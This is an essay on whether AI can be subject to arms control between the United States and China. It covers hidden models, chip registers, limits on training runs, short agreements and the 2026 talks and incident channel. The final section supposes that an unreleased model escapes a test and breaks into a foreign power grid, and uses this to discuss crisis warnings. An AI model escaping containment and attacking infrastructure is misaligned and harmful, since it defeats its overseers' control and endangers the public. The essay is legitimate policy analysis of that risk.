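The INF Treaty had a milder version of this problem. Inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 missiles, but they could not prove that none remained hidden. American officials required only that they be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A few hidden missiles would have been of doubtful use without trained crews, maintenance or test flights.

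A hidden model is harder to dismiss by that test, because a few copies might be enough to matter militarily. Accounts of chip use might reveal thousands of copies doing research, but probably not a few copies looking for flaws in an enemy's power grid.

### Whether AI is beyond arms control

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three purposes: disarmament, stability and advantage. Policymakers have often pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. For AI, disarmament would mean getting rid of dangerous models and proving that they are gone, which is probably unworkable. But an agreement that left both countries with powerful models would still serve stability if it made a sudden, secret leap in capability less likely.

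#### The concentration of chips

Advanced AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and their production is more concentrated than missile production ever was. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government with influence over these companies can therefore know roughly how many new chips exist and who bought them.

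So far, though, the United States has used this position to restrict China rather than to support a joint agreement. The best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, from the company's second tier, and in November 2026 Washington tightened controls on chips in other countries that Chinese firms could rent. These controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips, as President Trump acknowledged, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is probably many years behind. The best time to negotiate a register of chips may be before China catches up, because after that the register will be complete only if China agrees to open its factories to inspection.

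#### Limits on training and use

A limit on training would apply while the activity is still large and slow. Two countries could agree, for example, to notify each other and pass agreed safety tests before starting any training run above a certain size. Inspectors would check chips and data centres instead of searching for files. The limit would not affect models that already exist, and it would need to come down as training methods improve.

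Limits on use don't require anyone to count models, but violations may be hard to detect. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but didn't provide for inspections. Many countries kept stocks of the weapons and relied on the threat of retaliation to enforce the ban. This was possible because doctors can recognise the injuries a gas attack causes. A victim of hacking may not be able to tell whether an AI model carried out the attack, still less whether a person approved it.

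#### Agreements short enough to revise

SALT I's limit on launchers was to last five years and New START ten, but a lead in AI may last only months. New START took ten months to come into force after the two presidents signed it, and an AI agreement with limits written into its text could be out of date by the time it took effect. Governments could instead agree on the principles once and let a joint commission revise the numbers every few months. New START had a commission that could change some technical details without a new Senate vote.

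However, a state that expects an agreement to end soon has less to lose by breaking it. In the earlier example, the agreement was worth 20 to the state. If a shorter agreement is worth only 12, the rival needs at least a 63% chance of detecting a secret effort, instead of 33%. The state could safely accept at most 60%, so the agreement fails. The two sides would avoid much of this problem by making an agreement they both expect to last and revising it often.

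The claim that AI is beyond arms control is therefore too broad. Two rival states could plausibly verify limits on very large training runs if they registered their chips and admitted inspectors, but they could not verify that neither had a dangerous model in reserve. So far, actual rivals have agreed to much less than either kind of verification.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led a first round of talks on AI. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one added that AI must remain under human control.

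Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that neither government had explained what counts as an incident or what each would have to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Before either government could pass on a warning, it would need a rule requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning and who would staff the channel.

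Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they come without verification or enforcement. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps rivals take to reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings. Such measures require much less of each side than a treaty does. Neither side has to show the other its weights, its test results or a list of its models.

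#### The November meetings

Before the leaders' next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the dialogue most relevant to withheld models. Shared testing methods could help each side interpret the other's published scores, but exchanging methods wouldn't require either side to disclose its results.

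Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This commitment is broader than a similar one the two countries made in 2024 about nuclear weapons. It limits the use of AI, and neither government has proposed a way to check it.

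Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what they would be or when negotiations would begin. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz). On the day of the meeting, he had also told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. The two statements are compatible if he wants an arrangement with China alone, but they suggest he doesn't have an international inspectorate in mind.

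Officials had scheduled the next round of the US-China AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

#### What the channel could do about a withheld model

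If an unreleased American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, China might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning could help prevent retaliation, especially if it included technical details that Chinese engineers could use to stop the intrusion. Just calling the break-in an accident would be less convincing, since a deliberate attacker would say the same.

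But a useful warning would also reveal that the model existed and some of what it could do. The United States might hesitate to send it for the same reason that states refuse inspections. The two governments could make warnings easier to send by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts to share, such as which systems the model had reached and how to recognise its activity. The sender would not have to identify the model or describe its other abilities.
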